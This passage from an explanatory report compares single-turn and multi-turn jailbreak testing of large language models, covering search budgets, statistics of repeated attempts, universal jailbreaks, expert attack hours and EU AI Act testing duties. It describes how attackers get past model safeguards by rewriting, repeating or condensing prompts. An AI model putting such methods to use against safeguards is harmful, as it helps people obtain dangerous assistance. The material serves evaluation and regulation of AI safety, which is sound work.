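The results for the Amazon models give reason to suspect that the goals or attacks did differ. A multi-turn attacker can always open with the best single prompt available, so with the same goals, the same judge and an equally good attacker, a multi-turn test should find at least as many failures as a single-turn test. Yet the three Nova models had multi-turn rates between 26 and 35 points lower than their single-turn rates. Most likely, Cisco's single prompts exploited weaknesses that its multi-turn attacker never targeted. If the two tests differed in this way for Amazon's models, they also did for the others, so conversation alone cannot explain the positive gaps either.

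If regulators had required only multi-turn tests, Nova 2 Lite would have looked like the safest of the 15 models, even though about a third of single-prompt attacks succeeded against it.

### How much the search budget matters

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on how the number of tries affects attack success rates. When they cut the maximum from 50 exchanges per goal to ten, the success rates of three of their five multi-turn methods fell by 12 to 36 points on each of four models. The rates for the other two never changed by more than 8 points. Some methods evidently succeed by trying many different conversations, while others work well within a single one.

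The ranking of the methods changed when Zhang and colleagues controlled the budget and the judging. On GPT-5, the five methods had originally scored between 24.1% and 81.1%. With ten exchanges and three judges who all had to agree, they scored between 7.6% and 25.2%, and the method that had originally come last moved up to second.

Adapting to the model's replies seems to help even when the attacker has few tries. Two of the five methods write each message in response to the conversation so far, and under the stricter conditions they achieved 18.3% and 25.2% of the goals on GPT-5. The three that plan their messages in advance achieved between 7.6% and 11.3%. The methods also differ in other ways, but when Zhang and colleagues replaced only the part of one adaptive method that writes the messages, its success rate fell substantially. The study had no single-turn test, so it doesn't show what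 an attacker could have achieved with ten separate prompts.

Repeating the same conversation also raises success rates. Song and colleagues replayed their scripts up to ten times against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025. The share of scripts that succeeded at least once rose from just under 70% on the first try to about 89% after ten, and two judges gave nearly the same result. Multi-turn tests therefore need a stated number of attempts as much as single-turn tests do.

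### Whether the attack needs the whole conversation

The idea that conversations are especially dangerous owes much to a 2024 study by Li and colleagues. Professional red teamers conversed with models that had strong defences and achieved more than 70% of their goals, while automated single-turn attacks had achieved only single-digit success rates against such defences. The two kinds of attack differed both in who carried them out (skilled people or software) and in the number of turns, so the gap can't be attributed to conversation alone. Li and colleagues also published 537 of the successful conversations, which other researchers have since used.

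Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, condensed those conversations into single prompts. On four models from 2024, the single prompts often worked as well as the original conversations, and in the best case their success rate was 17.5 percentage points higher, so the attacks did not always need multiple turns. The comparison slightly favors the single prompts, because the researchers made three versions of each and also reported results for whichever did best. The single prompts also contained what the red teamers had written over a whole conversation, so someone starting from nothing might not have found them.

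Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, examined the same question on newer attacks. They took conversations in which an automated attacker had succeeded within five turns, removed the attacker's earliest messages, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. By varying how many messages they removed, they found the shortest ending of each attack that worked about as well as the full attack.

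On average, about half of the messages were enough for an attack to succeed. Among successful two-turn attacks, the last message worked alone in roughly 54% of cases for one attack method and 64% for another. Wei and colleagues also analysed 111 successful five-turn attacks, which needed an average of 51% of their messages, or between two and three. These figures may somewhat understate how much of the conversation matters, because each shorter version was a new attempt that could succeed by luck.

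Many successful multi-turn attacks therefore end with a prompt that a single-turn test could have used, if the testers had thought of it. Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker may still have needed the earlier turns to discover that prompt. Even after the cuts, the longer attacks typically needed more than one message, which suggests that the conversation itself helped them succeed. The results fit both explanations of the gap, and how much each contributes probably differs between attacks.

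### Retrying without a conversation

An attacker can also use what a refusal reveals to rewrite the prompt and send it in a new conversation. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models this way at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The test covered 7,826 harmful goals, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the reply as harmful.

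An automated attacker that repeatedly rewrote its prompts achieved 8.52% of the goals against Claude Opus 4.8, while a single persuasive prompt per goal achieved 3.00%. Franco also tried six fixed disguises on every goal, such as encoding the request, and only 0.17% of those attempts succeeded. The six disguises together therefore achieved at most about 1% of the goals, less than the single persuasive prompt, so the number of tries cannot fully explain why some attacks do better.

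Prompt quality also matters. Against Claude Fable 5.1, a single persuasive prompt achieved 7.63% of the goals, nearly as many as repeated rewriting, which achieved 8.75%. Against the earlier Claude Fable 5, the figures were 0.42% and 5.02%. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the difference between the two models, but both tests on each model used the same attacker. About half of the successes in the repeated attacks on both models came in the first of three steps, so longer searches added relatively little.

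A weak single-turn test can therefore exaggerate the advantage of multi-turn attacks. Promptfoo, which sells AI testing tools, gives a rough example in its *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025), a quick test run on the day OpenAI released the model. Plain harmful requests succeeded 4.3% of the time, single-turn jailbreaks 61.0% and multi-turn jailbreaks 78.5%. If Promptfoo had compared the multi-turn attacks only with the plain requests, the gap would have been about 74 points instead of about 18. Conley and Chang measured 4.74% for single-turn attacks and 23.50% for multi-turn attacks on the same model, but they used different prompts and judging, so neither source gives a definitive gap for GPT-5.2.

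### Results for newer models

The pattern also appears in newer models. Wei and colleagues ran two automated multi-turn methods on 159 goals against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Within five turns, the methods achieved 13.8% and 8.2% of the goals on GPT-5.6 Luna, and 46.5% and 26.4% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the researchers continued the failed conversations for another five turns, the totals rose to 22.0% and 15.1% on GPT-5.6 Luna, and to 54.7% and 46.5% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. A rule that required "a multi-turn test" without setting a minimum length would let a developer stop after five turns and report the lower figures.

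OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes single-turn and multi-turn tests, both run on the model without the additional safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. The single-turn test is a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier OpenAI models, and the score is the share that Astra refused. In the multi-turn test, attackers adapt to the model's answers, and OpenAI reports how the score changes with the number of attempts. With ten attempts, Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than its predecessors on both tests.

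Reporting results by number of attempts is more informative than a single multi-turn rate because it shows how well the model withstands repeated attempts. But the difference between OpenAI's two scores would not show the effect of conversation, since the attackers and the scoring also differ. The fixed prompts also make the older models look worse than a neutral set would. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected their lower scores because the prompts were designed to defeat such models.

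### A fair comparison

To find out what conversation adds, testers would have to keep everything else the same: the goals, the attacker model, the configuration, the judge and the total number of replies that the attacker receives. With ten replies per goal, they could compare three kinds of attack:

- ten separate prompts, all written before the attacker sees any reply
- ten separate prompts in new conversations, each written after the attacker has seen the earlier replies
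- one conversation of ten turns

Suppose there are 100 goals, and a test with one prompt per goal reaches 4 of them. Ten prompts written in advance reach 12, ten prompts that adapt to the replies reach 20, and ten-turn conversations reach 26. Comparing only the first and last tests gives a gap of 22 points between single-turn and multi-turn testing. The two tests in between show that 8 of those points come from extra tries, 8 from adapting to the replies, and only 6 from keeping everything in one conversation. If the judge assesses every reply separately, it has ten chances per goal to make a mistake in each of the three ten-prompt tests, so false successes are less likely to distort the comparison among them.

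The breakdown would help a developer choose safeguards. Limits on repeated requests, or checks for suspicious patterns across a user's chats, could reduce the gains from extra tries. A filter that reads the whole conversation would be more useful against attacks that build on earlier replies. A regulator may care less about the cause, because a real attacker can use whichever approach works. But if the rule doesn't set the number of replies, a developer can lower its attack success rate in either kind of test by giving the attacker fewer replies.

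## Sample size, repeated attempts and the limits of an average

An attack success rate is still an estimate after testers have fixed the goals, the judge and the number of replies. In the refund-bot test, 4 of 50 conversations ended in a bad refund, a rate of 8%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with this result, runs from about 3% to 19%. If the regulator's limit were 5%, the test would not show whether the bot met it.

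### How many attempts a claim needs

Now suppose the bot had refused all 50 customers. Its true rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Fifty failed attempts in a row rule out only success rates above about 6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a success, or about 4,700 if one attempt succeeds. The judge also has to be almost perfect, because false positives alone could push the measured rate above that limit.

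Comparing two models can also take a lot of data. To distinguish true rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂, testers need roughly this many independent attempts on each model:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 reflects two conventions, a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Distinguishing an attack success rate of 25% from one of 11% takes about 115 attempts per model, while distinguishing 11% from 8% takes about 1,500.

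Those are roughly the multi-turn rates that Conley and Chang measured for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite, with about 466 attacks per model. That sample was large enough to distinguish GPT-5.4 from Claude Opus 4.5 but too small to distinguish Claude Opus 4.5 from Nova 2 Lite, so Nova 2 Lite's place at the top of the multi-turn ranking may be due to chance.

### Attacks in the same conversation

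These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but attacks within one conversation are not. Once the refund bot has replied that a loose thread might be a fault, the customer's next few requests are more likely to work. Testers therefore learn less from ten attacks in one conversation than from ten attacks spread across ten conversations.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from each household. They correct for it with the design effect:

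design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of attempts per conversation and *r* is the correlation between their results. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative. Every attempt counts as independent if *r* is 0, but if *r* is 1, all the attempts in a conversation succeed or fail together and count as a single attempt.

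Conley and Chang's conversations contained about 4.8 attacks each. If *r* is 0.5, the design effect is 2.9, and the 466 attacks on each model are equivalent to about 161 independent ones. At a success rate of 25%, the margin of error then grows from 3.9 percentage points to 6.7. If *r* is 1, it grows to 8.6. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 would still be clear with that margin, but many smaller gaps in the ranking would not.

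Longer conversations do little to help. With *r* at 0.5, even a conversation with hundreds of attacks provides no more information than two independent attempts. Testers who wanted the equivalent of 1,500 independent attempts per model would need about 900 conversations of the length that Conley and Chang used.

Results also cluster by goal, because some requests are much easier to get past a model than others. If testers make five attempts at each of 200 goals, they have 1,000 results but only 200 goals, and another 200 goals might have been harder. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) addresses this problem for AI tests in general. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar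 questions.

For an attack success rate, the equivalent choice is between the rate for the 200 goals on the list and the rate for all the harmful requests the list represents. A regulator would usually care about the wider rate, since attackers don't keep to the list. The estimate of that rate is more uncertain, because it depends on which goals happened to be in the test. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the publication, says that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions.

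NIST recommends that evaluators state which of these quantities they are estimating, choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. Running each question several times makes the estimates more precise. Keller and colleagues also demonstrate generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. This method often gives narrower confidence intervals but requires more assumptions about the data. The demonstration used 22 language models and ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, so it doesn't show how well the method works on attacks.

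Repeated runs also show how much a model's results vary between attempts at the same question, which an average does not show and which matters a great deal to an attacker who can try again. The models in NIST's analysis scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. On the set about simple tables, they were fairly consistent on any given question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the set about logical fallacies, their scores differed less between questions, but their answers to the same question varied more.

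### What happens when the attacker tries again

If each attempt at a single goal succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 minus the chance that all of them fail, or 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a whole test, evaluators have to apply this formula to each goal separately and then average the results, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains. Putting the average success rate into the formula gives the same answer only if every goal is equally vulnerable.

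The table shows three imaginary models. Each has a success rate of 1% when the attacker gets one attempt per goal.

| How vulnerable the goals are | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal succeeds 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| One goal in ten succeeds 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One goal in a hundred always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

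A test with one attempt per goal cannot distinguish between these models. A persistent attacker would eventually get almost anything from the model in the top row, while the developer of the model in the bottom row has one weakness to fix.

Real systems differ in the same way. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 goals on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024, with different defences in place. One defence stopped 99.8% of individual attempts but failed at least once on 12 goals. Another stopped only 95.6% and failed at least once on 10. If every goal had been equally vulnerable, the formula would predict about 18 and 99 goals, so the second defence's failures must have been concentrated on a few goals. The second defence let through more than twenty times as many attempts as the first, but an attacker with 100 tries at each goal would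 have succeeded on about the same number of goals against either.

A model that resists every request on the first try can still fail when the requests are repeated. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023. None succeeded when sent once. The researchers then sent each request 100 times, in the same words and at an ordinary temperature setting. A Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's scoring instructions judged that half of the requests succeeded at least once. Some of these successes may be false positives, since the researchers did not check the verdicts against human labels. They recommend that testers sample the same number of replies for every attack and report how failures accumulate over repeated tries.

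### Predicting the curve from a small sample

Measuring success within 1,000 attempts directly on 200 goals would take up to 200,000 attempts, more than most testers can run. Testers can instead make 100 attempts at each goal and put the share that succeed into the formula as that goal's *p*, but this tends to make the model look too safe. A goal with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts. The formula would then give a zero chance of success within 1,000 attempts, although an attacker who made that many would almost certainly succeed.

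Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead estimate how vulnerability is spread over all the goals. They assume that the goals' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and find the curve that best fits the observed counts. If testers have measured success within *n* attempts, the prediction for a larger number *N* is:

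success within *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − success within *n*) × (*n* ÷ *N*)^*α*

The exponent *α* comes from the fitted curve. It is smaller when more goals have success rates close to zero, and a smaller *α* means the overall success rate rises more slowly. For example, if attackers achieve 40% of goals within 100 attempts and *α* is 0.4, the formula predicts that they will achieve about 76% within 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench goals, with 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They used 100 attempts per goal to predict success within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that extra attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that alters prompts at random did worse than a specially trained attack model on the first attempt but was ahead by the fifteenth.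 After 1,000 attempts, the random attack had succeeded on 92.6% of the goals, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

Kazdan and colleagues use a similar curve but direct more attempts at the goals with the fewest successes so far, because those goals determine the results after many attempts. They checked the method's predictions against data sets with 10,000 attempts per problem and found them more accurate than those of earlier methods. They could not test predictions about goals achieved less than once in 10,000 attempts. They also note that a beta curve may not match the real spread of difficulty in a particular test.

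A developer with a billion daily requests has to worry about still rarer failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each of a few hundred queries would produce a harmful answer, and extrapolated from the ten most dangerous ones. In tests on Claude models from 2024, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, and their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. That may be accurate enough for deciding where to look for problems, but a regulator could hardly use it to enforce a limit of 0.1%.

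All of these methods assume that the attacker does not learn from earlier attempts. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that adapt to earlier results, so the turns of a conversation cannot be treated as separate attempts. Testers can instead count a whole conversation as one attempt and start each new one afresh. But a real attacker would remember what worked in the last conversation, so the true curve could rise faster than the predicted one.

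### When one working method is enough

For some harms, no average is much use. Suppose testers try 1,000 jailbreak methods on 100 requests for help with weapons, and 999 methods always fail while one works on 90 requests. The attack success rate is 0.09%, which would meet a limit of 0.1%. But somebody who wants to build a weapon needs only the one method that works, and can share it with others.

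The average attack success rate is more informative for consumer fraud, because the damage grows with the number of bad refunds. With biological weapons, a single serious success could outweigh any number of refusals. For severe harms, it therefore makes more sense to ask whether a universal jailbreak exists, how hard it is to find, and how useful the resulting answers are.

In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe. Davies has in mind harmful projects that need many exchanges with the model, so the jailbreak has to keep working. Success within *k* attempts doesn't measure this reliability, because one lucky reply is enough to count as a success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes the opposite measure, which counts a goal as reached only if all *k* attempts succeed.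 If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, ten in a row succeed about 35% of the time. With a 50% chance per attempt, ten in a row succeed about once in a thousand times.

FAR.AI's test for its *AI Security Leaderboard* uses a threshold instead. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of the 72 goals in a domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each candidate on eight goals per domain and tested only the promising ones on the full set.

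Failing to find a universal jailbreak does not prove that none exists. FAR.AI drew 1,000 candidates at random from more than 100 million possible combinations of known techniques, and none was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, up to 0.3% of the combinations, or about 300,000, could still work. An experienced red-teamer also put together 500 candidates by hand, and none of those was universal either. But FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which it considers especially effective against the strongest safeguards.

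Others did find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* mentions one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch. OpenAI fixed those particular jailbreaks before release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

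The number of successes is also a poor measure of what the attacker gained. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, one attack on a small 2024 model from Meta succeeded on 67 of 100 goals by the usual criterion, but produced specific, usable help on only 24. FAR.AI's judges check that a reply is relevant and contains enough of the harmful details on a checklist, but not that those details are correct. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, an effect known as the "jailbreak tax". FAR.AI cites newer work in which the effect disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't count on it.

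The most direct way to measure usefulness is an uplift study, which compares people who have access to a model with people who don't. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes one in which non-experts wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure with viruses. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet. This result concerns the model's abilities, not its safeguards, but it indicates how useful a jailbreak could be.

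### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested by the end of 2025. These jailbreaks reliably drew out forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. A rule banning the release of any model with a universal jailbreak would have blocked all of these systems. The institute therefore also measures how long its experts take to find one.

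Its best-known result compares two leading systems, released six months apart and tested on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The UK government called this a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations" in its press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

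That wording makes the finding sound more general than it is. The figure comes from one pair of systems in one of the best-defended domains, and the institute reports much less progress elsewhere. Davies gives an example in which attacks took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The institute also found little relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. Resistance depended on how much work the developer had put into the model's defences.

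Each time also comes from a single search, which is a very small sample. As a rough model, suppose an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any minute of searching. One search that ended after seven hours would then be compatible with an average of anything from about 2 to about 275 hours, and a 40-fold difference between two single searches would be barely statistically significant. The new safeguards probably did help, given how different the two successful attacks were, but the 40-fold figure is very rough.

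The 2026 figures concern cyberattacks, so they don't continue the same series. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, Penligent reports only that some of the jailbreaks took hours. So experts could still break leading models within a working day, at least before the developer's last round of fixes, but we can't tell from these figures whether the time needed is still rising.

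Expert hours are hard to standardise because they depend on the expert as well as the model. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its own staff. Experts also have an advantage if they already know a method that worked on a similar model, or if the developer has told them how the safeguards work. The hours needed also depend on the tools available. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. After that, an expert could achieve more in an hour, so a model with unchanged safeguards could appear to have become weaker.

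FAR.AI avoids some of these problems by measuring money instead of time. It estimates what an attacker with its software would spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak by random search. The estimate is about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives only a lower bound of about $14,000, because the search found none. Anyone with the same software could repeat the measurement, which is an advantage over expert hours. But FAR.AI warns that the estimates are useful mainly for comparing models, because an attacker without its tools would face different costs. The estimates also don't cover a skilled person who doesn't search at random.

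A rule based on the hours experts need to find a jailbreak would have to specify the experts' qualifications, their tools, what the developer tells them, the domain, and the share of requests on which a jailbreak must work. It would also have to set a maximum search time, because otherwise equally secure models could get different results. A developer whose experts found nothing in 40 hours would report "more than 40 hours", while one that allowed only 10 hours would have to report "more than 10".

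## What European Union law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, requires developers of the most capable AI models to carry out and document adversarial testing. It does not set a number of turns, a method for calculating attack success rates or a maximum acceptable rate. A voluntary Code of Practice adds detail. Its rules do not mention multi-turn attacks, but developers would struggle to meet them by testing only with single prompts. Most of the results go to the regulator and stay confidential.

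The Act's testing duties apply to some providers, its term for companies that develop an AI model or system and put it on the market. They cover providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These are models so capable that they could cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. The current threshold is 10^25 computing operations in training, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

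The refund bot probably belongs to neither group. Its provider would have to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, but the Act would not require anyone to test the bot adversarially before launch.

### The most capable models

Article 55(1)(a) requires developers to evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing aimed at identifying and reducing systemic risks. This duty clearly covers testing whether an attacker can talk a model into helping with a biological weapon, but probably not whether a user can get it to insult somebody.

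The reference to standardised protocols is optimistic, because testers have not agreed on one for jailbreaks. Under Annex XI, developers must document their evaluation strategy in detail, including the results, criteria and metrics, but they can design their own tests instead of using the available public protocols.

A separate item in the annex requires a description of the measures for adversarial testing "where applicable". Article 55 requires this testing as part of model evaluation, so it is not optional despite that wording, and its results and metrics should go into the file with those from other evaluations. A developer that uses an attack success rate would have to explain it, but the annex does not require developers to use one or to report single-turn and multi-turn results separately.

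Article 55 also gives developers several ways to show that they comply. Once a European harmonised standard exists, developers that follow it will be legally presumed to have met the duties it covers. Until then, they can rely on a code of practice or show the European Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

### High-risk systems

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness here mainly means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use the system. Deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. Providers must, where appropriate, take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", a phrase that reasonably describes jailbreaks.

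Article 15 is harder to apply to a conversation. Suppose a job applicant spends ten messages persuading a screening bot to raise a score. Article 15 protects systems against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities, but the employer invited this applicant to talk to the bot. A provider could argue that the rule on attacks doesn't apply, while a regulator could answer that nobody authorised the applicant to change the score. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal challenges and shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55.

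Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, but this does not set a minimum score. The closest the AI Act comes to one is in Article 9, which requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The provider chooses the thresholds, though they must suit the system's purpose. The provider of the screening bot could commit to an attack success rate below 2% for single prompts and set no threshold for conversations.

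The disclosure rules treat accuracy and robustness differently. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics for it in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that customers can expect. It mentions metrics only for accuracy, so a provider could arguably describe robustness in words. Annex IV requires providers to include the metrics for robustness in the technical documentation, together with test logs and signed test reports.

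As a result, the authorities can see an attack success rate that may never reach customers. Customers should still learn of serious weaknesses, because Article 13 also covers known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect robustness or cybersecurity. If the provider knows that users can get past its screening bot's safeguards in long conversations, the instructions should mention it.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. This was mainly because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates generally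 remain exempt until their design changes significantly.

### The Code of Practice

For the most capable models, much of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts wrote it in working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list.

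Signatories can use the code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but the Commission can still find that they have broken the law. The Digital Omnibus states that codes of practice do not grant a presumption of compliance, although CSET wrote in July 2025 that regulators would presume that signatories comply.

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking as an example. How robust they must be depends partly on how the developer releases the model. The code lets each developer define its own criteria for acceptable risk and sets no maximum attack success rate. The developer adds a safety margin to allow for attackers getting past the safeguards, and may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

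Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test whether their safeguards work, including against jailbreaks. The more the decision to release a model relies on those safeguards, the more testing they need. For example, refusals need more thorough testing in a model that could help someone build a weapon but normally refuses than in one that lacks the knowledge to help. Developers must also consider whether anyone has already got past the safeguards, and how likely the safeguards are to become less effective.

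The code's rules on scientific quality address several weaknesses of published attack success rates. Evaluations must be valid and reproducible. The glossary suggests that developers can show this with large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and repeated runs under different conditions, including prompts of different strength. But these are only examples, and the code does not specify how many attempts are enough.

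The developer must also have independent external evaluators test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

Earlier drafts of the code attached performance indicators to its measures. The third draft, published in March 2025, dropped them, and the final safety chapter has none. The recitals, which explain the chapter's principles, suggest a plausible reason. They describe finding the most effective methods as "an evolving challenge" and welcome alternative approaches that are more efficient and at least as safe. A fixed indicator could have discouraged developers from adopting better tests. But without one, two signatories can measure resistance to jailbreaks in ways that cannot be compared.

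### Whether the code already requires multi-turn tests

The term "multi-turn" occurs only once in the Safety and Security chapter, in Appendix 1.4, which lists the risks that every signatory must assess. It appears under harmful manipulation, in a reference to models that become better at persuading or deceiving people "through multi-turn interactions". This describes a model manipulating its users rather than users jailbreaking a model. The passages on adversarial pressure and on testing safeguards do not mention the number of turns.

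There is still a good argument that the code indirectly requires multi-turn tests. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to be at least as able as likely misusers to draw out what the model can do. Anyone with access to a chatbot can send a second message, so testers who send only one are more limited than the least skilled attacker. It also requires tests to match the model's expected use, which for a chatbot is conversation.

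The same appendix requires state-of-the-art techniques, and the glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond accepted best practice. Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, already publish multi-turn results, so a competitor would struggle to argue that single-prompt testing goes beyond best practice.

A developer could reply that Appendix 3.2 is about a model's abilities, not its safeguards. The code calls this work "model elicitation", and it includes fine-tuning, further training that can remove a model's refusals. Under the code, evaluators should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A model without refusals will usually answer the first request, so testers don't need to hold a conversation to find out what it can do.

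That reply works for tests of dangerous abilities, but Appendix 3.3 separately requires developers to test the safeguards, which they can do only with the safeguards switched on. Appendix 3.2 applies to model evaluations in general, so it should cover these tests too. The testers would then have to be as good at jailbreaking as the people likely to misuse the model.

The developer might also argue that the code requires testers to match attackers' ability, not their methods, and that a large set of well-designed single prompts may be as effective as conversation. This is sometimes true, as Ha and colleagues found when they condensed successful conversations into single prompts. But when Cisco tested GPT-5.4, multi-turn attacks succeeded far more often than its single prompts. A developer would therefore probably have to run a multi-turn test to show that single prompts were as effective.

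Together, the two appendices make it hard to justify testing a chatbot's safeguards only with single prompts if the decision to release it depends on those safeguards. But they don't specify how to design a multi-turn test or how long it should be, so a developer could stop after a few turns and still say it had done multi-turn testing. The argument also covers only systemic risks, so it would not require developers to test for jailbreaks that help with lesser harms such as small-scale refund fraud.

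### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

Signatories must give a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time they release the model. Measure 7.3 requires the report to include all evaluation results that help to explain the systemic risks. Signatories must describe how they ran and scored each test and how the scores differ between versions of the model and between test settings. The AI Office should therefore receive both sets of results if a signatory ran both single-turn and multi-turn tests.

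The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show what kind of test the developer ran, but are too few to estimate the success rate well. If 11.16% of attacks succeed, as in Cisco's multi-turn test of Claude Opus 4.5, five random samples have a 55% chance of including no successful attacks. The samples can also be single replies, which would not show how an attack developed over a conversation. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and developers must include whole sequences of steps if these matter for understanding a risk.

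Developers have to update the report when new evidence seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. A newly published attack method could have that effect. For their most capable models, they must normally send an update at least every six months.

The public sees much less, because under Measure 10.2 signatories publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and they can remove details that would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. CSET criticises these limits for reducing public scrutiny. A detailed account of a successful jailbreak would help others repeat it, so some secrecy is reasonable, but this is a weak reason for withholding a success rate or the number of attempts or turns.

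The table shows who receives the main kinds of information under the Act and the code.

| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Evaluation results and metrics for the most capable models (Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
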